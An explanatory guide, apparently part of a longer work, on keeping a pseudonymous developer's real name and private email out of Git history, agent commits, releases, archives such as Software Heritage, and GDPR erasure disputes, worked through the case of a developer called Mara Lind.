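A project's administrators can set stricter rules for everyone who pushes. On GitHub, organisations with an Enterprise plan can require the author's or committer's email address to match a pattern. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, when a commit fails this check, GitHub doesn't update the branch, but the commit still enters the repository and can be opened there. So in a public repository, a private address could be readable even though GitHub reported an error. The rules don't apply to commits already in the repository.

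GitHub's documentation contradicts itself about squash merges. According to one note, every commit on the merged branch must satisfy the rules, but according to a later passage, GitHub ignores those commits and checks only the combined one. A project that depends on this behavior should test it in a private repository. GitHub intends these rules to make commits more consistent and doesn't present them as a security measure.

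GitLab's version, available on its paid Premium and Ultimate plans, is better suited to privacy. The server checks push rules before it accepts a push, and Git normally keeps incoming commits in a temporary area until then, so a rejected address should not enter the repository. GitLab's *Push rules* describes a rule that requires both the author's and the committer's address to match a pattern. Another rejects commit messages that contain certain text, which can include trailers. An administrator can also require the author's name to match the name on the GitLab account, which would block a commit that pairs "Mara Lind" with graywren's address, but GitLab applies this rule only when the author and committer have the same address.

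GitLab can reject a commit whose committer address doesn't belong to the person pushing, but this rule isn't meant to keep private addresses out of commits. Mara's private address would pass once she had verified it. The rules that check people's identities cover commits but not tags, so a release tag could still publish her real name.

### False alarms and published history

A check that raises the same false alarm every day soon becomes useless, because operators learn to dismiss its warnings without reading them and may then dismiss a real one. According to one report, a tool called privacy-guard flagged an author whose identity was already public as a severe problem on every push.

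One proposed remedy is to compare each identity with the repository's published history and report only new ones. This would end the repeated warnings and need no setup. GitHub does something similar for passwords and keys. It doesn't block a push for containing a secret if it has already opened an alert about that secret in the same repository.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because an address can be in the history without its owner's agreement. Graywren's public history has contained `mara.lind@example.com` since the project's first week. A check that allows any address already in the history would accept this one in every future commit, even though it was leaked. GitHub's rule for secrets is easier to defend, since the open alert still reminds someone to act and the owner can replace an exposed key, whereas Mara can't stop her old address from identifying her.

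The first push has no published history to compare with. A check that treats everything as new will warn about every identity, but one that treats an empty history as approval will let through a wrong identity when catching it would help most. A milder problem occurs when Mara replaces graywren's address with a new one. The check warns her although nothing is wrong, but it needs to do so only once.

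History can still help to draft the approved list. This command shows every author and committer on the public main branch:

```
git log origin/main --format='%an <%ae>%n%cn <%ce>' | sort -u
```

Mara would approve graywren's no-reply address and refuse the private one. The check would then accept the no-reply address silently and block the private one, however often it appears in the history. It would prompt her once about each new identity and add her answer to the list. Privacy-guard's public author would have triggered one prompt instead of a warning with every push.

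Approval should also apply to one repository at a time. Mara's real name is public in her old coursework, and she may be happy with that, but that doesn't make it acceptable in graywren's project.

### Separate accounts for agents

Some operators give the agent its own account on the code host. This keeps their usual name and email address out of the author line if they set all four Git variables. They can also limit which repositories the agent can change and require a person to approve its work. Operators seldom do this mainly for privacy. Mux recommends it for clear attribution and to prevent accidental damage, and Poehnelt recommends it to tell human and agent commits apart and to control access.

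Mux's suggestions include the username `yourname-agent`, the author name "Your Name (Agent)" and the address `yourname+ai@example.com`. Most mail services ignore the plus sign and what follows it, so anyone can work out the main address. If Mara copied the pattern with her private address, she would publish `mara.lind+ai@example.com`. The name "graywren-agent" with a separate mailbox or its own no-reply address would reveal only the pseudonym she already uses.

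Credentials, like the author line, can reveal who is behind a commit. If the agent commits as "graywren-agent" but pushes with a key from Mara's personal GitHub account, GitHub's activity records can show that her account made the push. Poehnelt avoids this by giving the agent's account its own SSH key, which Git uses to log in. An SSH signature contains the public key, so signing both Mara's and graywren's commits with one key would also connect them.

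Some vendors provide a shared identity instead. The coding agent Cyrus commits by default under the name "cyrusagent" with that account's no-reply address, which doesn't identify the customer. People who host Cyrus themselves change the name in the global Git settings of the account that runs it. A self-hosted copy on Mara's laptop might therefore use the real name already stored in those settings, so she should inspect its first commit before pushing.

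Mux also describes a simpler option, in which the operator keeps their own account and a hook adds a co-author line for the agent. This hides nothing about the operator, and neither does Claude Code's default trailer. Copilot's cloud agent lists the operator as the co-author instead, which still names them.

Even a carefully separated agent account doesn't hide who owns the repository it works in. That is fine for Mara if the owner is graywren. But if the same account also contributes to a project under her real name, its public activity connects the two identities, so she needs a separate agent account for each. An agent account also doesn't remove identifying paths or data from the published files.

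## Removing an identity that has already been published

How completely Mara Lind can remove her name depends on how widely it has been copied. She can easily correct a commit that never left her laptop. A pushed commit may already be in strangers' copies of the repository, and a released program may be on computers she will never know about.

### A commit still on the laptop

If only the latest commit is wrong, the agent can correct the Git settings and amend it with a command that Aident AI recommends:

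```
git commit --amend --reset-author --no-edit
```

If several commits are wrong, the agent can combine them into one, as in the check on Mara's release, or amend each in turn:

```
git rebase -r origin/main --exec \
  'git commit --amend --reset-author --no-edit'
```

This makes Mara's current identity the author of every commit since `origin/main`, including any that somebody else wrote. Neither command changes commit messages, so a trailer with her private address needs a separate edit.

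Aident AI tells operators to stop and coordinate with the repository's owners before rewriting more than one commit, even if the commits are unpushed. That seems too cautious when nobody else has the commits. The command `git branch -r --contains`, followed by a commit's hash, lists the remote branches that contained it when the laptop last contacted the remote. A push to a fork (someone's own copy of the repository on the host) or to a draft pull request also counts as publication.

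By default, Git keeps the old commits on the laptop for at least 30 days after branches stop using them, in case the user wants them back. An ordinary push doesn't send them, but an agent that uploads the whole project folder, including the hidden `.git` folder, would publish them.

### Rewriting pushed history

Mara's most damaging trace is the commit by `graywren <mara.lind@example.com>` from the project's first week. The agent can correct it with git filter-repo, which writes a new version of the history and then deletes the original, according to Debian's *GIT-FILTER-REPO(1)*.

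The tool needs an identity map, a text file that gives the correct name and address for each old one. Mara's could have two lines:

```
graywren <12345678+graywren@users.noreply.github.com> <mara.lind@example.com>
graywren <12345678+graywren@users.noreply.github.com>
```

The first line replaces her private address wherever it appears as an identity. The second corrects the name on commits that already have the no-reply address, such as the one with the name "Mara Lind". According to Ubuntu's manual page for the tool, the replacements apply to authors, committers and the people who created tags.

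The agent saves the map outside the repository, makes a fresh clone and runs these commands there:

```
git filter-repo --sensitive-data-removal --mailmap ../identity-map
git log --all --format='%an <%ae>%n%cn <%ce>' | sort -u
git push --force --mirror origin
```

The second command lists the remaining identities so that Mara can check them. The third is a forced push, which overwrites the branches and tags on GitHub and discards anything other people pushed during the cleanup. GitHub warns that the rewrite cannot be undone after this step.

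The map doesn't affect commit messages or files. `--replace-message` replaces listed strings in commit messages, and `--replace-text` replaces them in files but skips binary files. If the agent committed a compiled program or a notebook with customers' data, it is safer to delete the file from the whole history with `--invert-paths --path demo.ipynb`. This also deletes the latest, clean version, which the agent has to add again. If the file once had another name, the agent has to list that name too.

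Each commit contains its parent's hash, so correcting a commit from the first week changes almost every commit hash in the project. Links to the old commits no longer lead to the current history, and git filter-repo removes signatures, even from commits older than the corrected one. Anyone who has cloned the repository should replace the clone with a new one. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, a collaborator who pulls and then pushes from an old clone will put the sensitive data back.

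### What survives on GitHub

After a forced push, GitHub warns, the old commits may still be available in:

- clones on other people's computers
- forks on GitHub
- pull requests that refer to them
- cached views, which are pages that GitHub still shows to anyone who has a commit's hash

A stranger may not have to guess the hash, since GH Archive's records or a copy of Mara's program may contain it.

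The repository's owner can't remove the pull-request references or cached views without GitHub Support. Support will remove them and delete the stored commits once the owner has cleaned everything else and no fork contains the data. But GitHub says Support won't remove "non-sensitive data" and helps only when replacing a password or key can't remove the risk. An email address seems to meet the second condition, but it is unclear whether GitHub would consider it sensitive.

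If the address is in someone else's repository, Mara can ask the owner to remove it. GitHub also has a private information policy, under which it can make an owner choose between removing the information, disputing the request and having the repository disabled. But GitHub reserves this process for information that poses a specific security risk, such as physical danger or identity theft, and sends ordinary privacy complaints elsewhere, so someone hiding from a stalker has a much better case than someone who wants less spam. The request has to give line numbers within files, which works for an address in a log but not for one in a commit's author line. It also has to name any forks, because GitHub doesn't look for them.

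### Why `.mailmap` removes nothing

Git can also read an identity map from a `.mailmap` file in the repository. Commands such as `git log` and `git shortlog` then show the new name, but the commits and their hashes stay the same. Anyone can see the original with `git log --no-mailmap`.

A `.mailmap` file suits people who want colleagues to see their current name. In *Using git mailmap when names change (or you mess up your email)*, a developer describes coming out at work and finding an old name throughout the team's commit logs. Many code editors also display the commit author's name beside each line. Rewriting the history would have meant stopping everyone's work, so the developer used `.mailmap`, which changes the name Git displays but leaves the old one in the commits.

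Publishing a `.mailmap` would be worse for Mara than doing nothing, because it would list her private address beside graywren's, and a reader could find the connection without searching the history.

### Released programs and packages

Publishing a clean version doesn't remove the old one. If version 1.0 contains the path `/Users/mlind` and the agent publishes 1.1 without it, anyone can still download 1.0 until someone withdraws it.

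For a program on GitHub's release page, the agent can delete the file and upload a corrected one, unless the project uses GitHub's option to make releases immutable. Package registries have stricter rules:

| Registry | Can the owner delete a version? | Can the owner replace it under the same number? |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Within 72 hours, if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. | No |
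| PyPI (Python Package Index) | Yes | No, a deleted file's name can't be used again |
| GitHub's container registry | Yes, but for a public package with more than 5,000 downloads of any version, only through Support | Yes, by moving the tag to a new image |

Registries change their deletion rules, so Mara should check the current policy before relying on a late deletion. PEP 763, a 2024 proposal for PyPI, would limit most deletions to the first 72 hours after upload.

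npm and PyPI also offer milder steps that don't protect her. Deprecating a version on npm only adds a warning. "Yanking" a release on PyPI makes installers normally skip it, but anyone who asks for that exact version still gets it.

A container image packages a program with its file system. Moving the tag "1.0" to a clean image leaves the old image available under its digest, a hash of its contents, until the owner deletes it. Images consist of layers, and a file added in one layer and deleted in the next is still in the download, so the agent has to rebuild the image without the file.

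The best order is to publish a clean version, so that users have something to move to, and then delete the old one. Deletion doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, or copies on mirrors (servers that duplicate a registry) that don't apply the registry's deletions. If the agent signed with gitsign, the entry in Sigstore's public log also remains, because the log only accepts additions.

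### Archives and research copies

Software Heritage, an archive run under the French research institute Inria, tries to preserve all public source code and its development history. Its *Archive content policy* offers two remedies to people who change their name or address, in cases that Inria's data protection notice covers. If the owner has corrected the main repository, the archive can save the new version and remove the old one. Otherwise, it can hide content or replace the name when it displays the commits. So Mara would do better to rewrite her repository before she applies.

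Software Heritage's statements aren't entirely consistent. In its data protection notice, it says that it keeps personal data indefinitely and can't alter or delete anything in the development history, only change how it appears. Mara should ask which remedy she will get.

According to Software Heritage's *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive*, the display method uses a private table that matches old email addresses to current names. The method covers commits and releases but not the contents of files, so a copyright line with Mara's name would stay. When the archive removes content instead, it first saves an encrypted copy so the content can be recovered.

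Giovanni Biscuolo quotes a developer who rejected the display method and wanted the archive to change the data itself. The developer didn't trust the organisation to hold a rule containing their old name forever. The same objection applies to Mara, since the table would record the link between her address and graywren. Inria has also put the problem to France's national ethics committee. In its opinion, the committee notes that some people ask for changes because an old identity causes them suffering or puts them at risk, and that some of the works have several authors (CCNE, 2023).

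Removing content from the main Software Heritage archive doesn't automatically remove it from the archive's mirrors, which operate under their own countries' laws. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* asks mirror operators to hide the content quickly, then decide whether to delete it. It also warns that a list of removals can help someone with access to a mirror find and copy the content others wanted removed. Withholding the list wouldn't prevent this, because anyone can identify the removals by comparing two of the archive's public exports.

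Research collections such as World of Code take snapshots, and a later rewrite doesn't change snapshots researchers have already downloaded. Software Heritage's *Ethical Charter for using the archive data* tells researchers not to publish a complete database of developers' email addresses. This rule may limit the spread of Mara's address, but it doesn't remove the address from anyone's copy.

### Commit data under the GDPR

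The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A real name or private address in a commit qualifies, and a pseudonym can too if someone can link it to its owner.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on several grounds, such as when the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose, or when the person has withdrawn consent and the holder has no other legal basis for processing it. The exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims, and archiving in the public interest or research that erasure would seriously impair. An archive such as Software Heritage can therefore make a stronger case for keeping a commit than an ordinary website can.

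It is disputed whether the right to erasure applies to Git history. Backes (2018), in *GDPR compliance best practices?*, asked Git's developers how to handle erasure requests when removing a name changes the hashes. In the same discussion, David Lang passed on a reply from GitHub, which argued that the right covers only data it processes solely on the basis of consent, and that it keeps commit history to protect the integrity of the record.

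Backes answered that consent is only one of the grounds in Article 17, and that integrity might justify storing an author's name but not publishing it. He is right about the grounds, since the article requires only one. But a host can still argue that the name remains necessary while people use the code, or that an exception applies.

GitHub's privacy statement of April 2026 recognises a right to erasure "under specific conditions" but doesn't mention commit history. GitLab says it can't erase personal data embedded in a contribution to someone else's public project because this "would break the project", although it will redact comments.

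A GitLab proposal would avoid the conflict by storing a random identifier in each commit and the author's details in a separate table, where an administrator could change them. But the server would have to alter each commit after the push, which would change its hash and make it differ from the developer's copy.

No court or regulator seems to have published a decision on whether a host must erase an author line from Git history. Biscuolo's message mentions that the French regulator, CNIL, became involved in the developer's dispute, but the developer did not expect it to act.

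The law is clearer about the customers in Mara's notebook. If she handles their data on her client's behalf and publishes it by mistake, Article 33 requires her to tell the client without undue delay. The client then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Deleting the notebook doesn't remove either duty.

### Mara Lind's decision

If Mara had published a password, she could change it and make every copy useless. TheServerSide's *Git commit config and credential confusion causes consternation for customers* cites UK researchers' estimate that 50,000 to 100,000 people have typed login details into Git's name and email fields. It recommends that those who have pushed such a commit change their password instead of searching for copies. GitHub also advises replacing an exposed secret first and notes that rewriting the history may then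 be unnecessary.

Mara could close the mailbox to escape the phishing messages, but `mara.lind@example.com` would still contain her name and match her older commits elsewhere. Removing copies of the address is the only thing that helps with this, and she can't know when she has found them all.

Rewriting the history is worth the trouble if the repository has no forks or other contributors, because it removes the address from future clones and snapshots and inconveniences almost no one. In a popular project, it could expose Mara further by drawing attention to a commit that nobody had looked at for years. GitHub warns that people with an old clone will notice that the histories differ and can compare them to find what the owner removed.

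Suppose graywren's repository has no forks and one old pull request. Mara should rewrite the history, ask GitHub Support to clear the pull request and cached views, rebuild the program from the corrected commit, and delete the old download. Then she can apply to Software Heritage. If she added the private address to graywren's GitHub account, she should also remove it so that GitHub stops matching the address to the account.

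If the project has many active forks, she may do better to leave the commit alone and correct only what she publishes next. If her safety depends on nobody connecting the two names, neither course is enough, because the address has been public since the project began. She should assume that someone has a copy and publish future work under a new pseudonym, with separate accounts and no reference to graywren.
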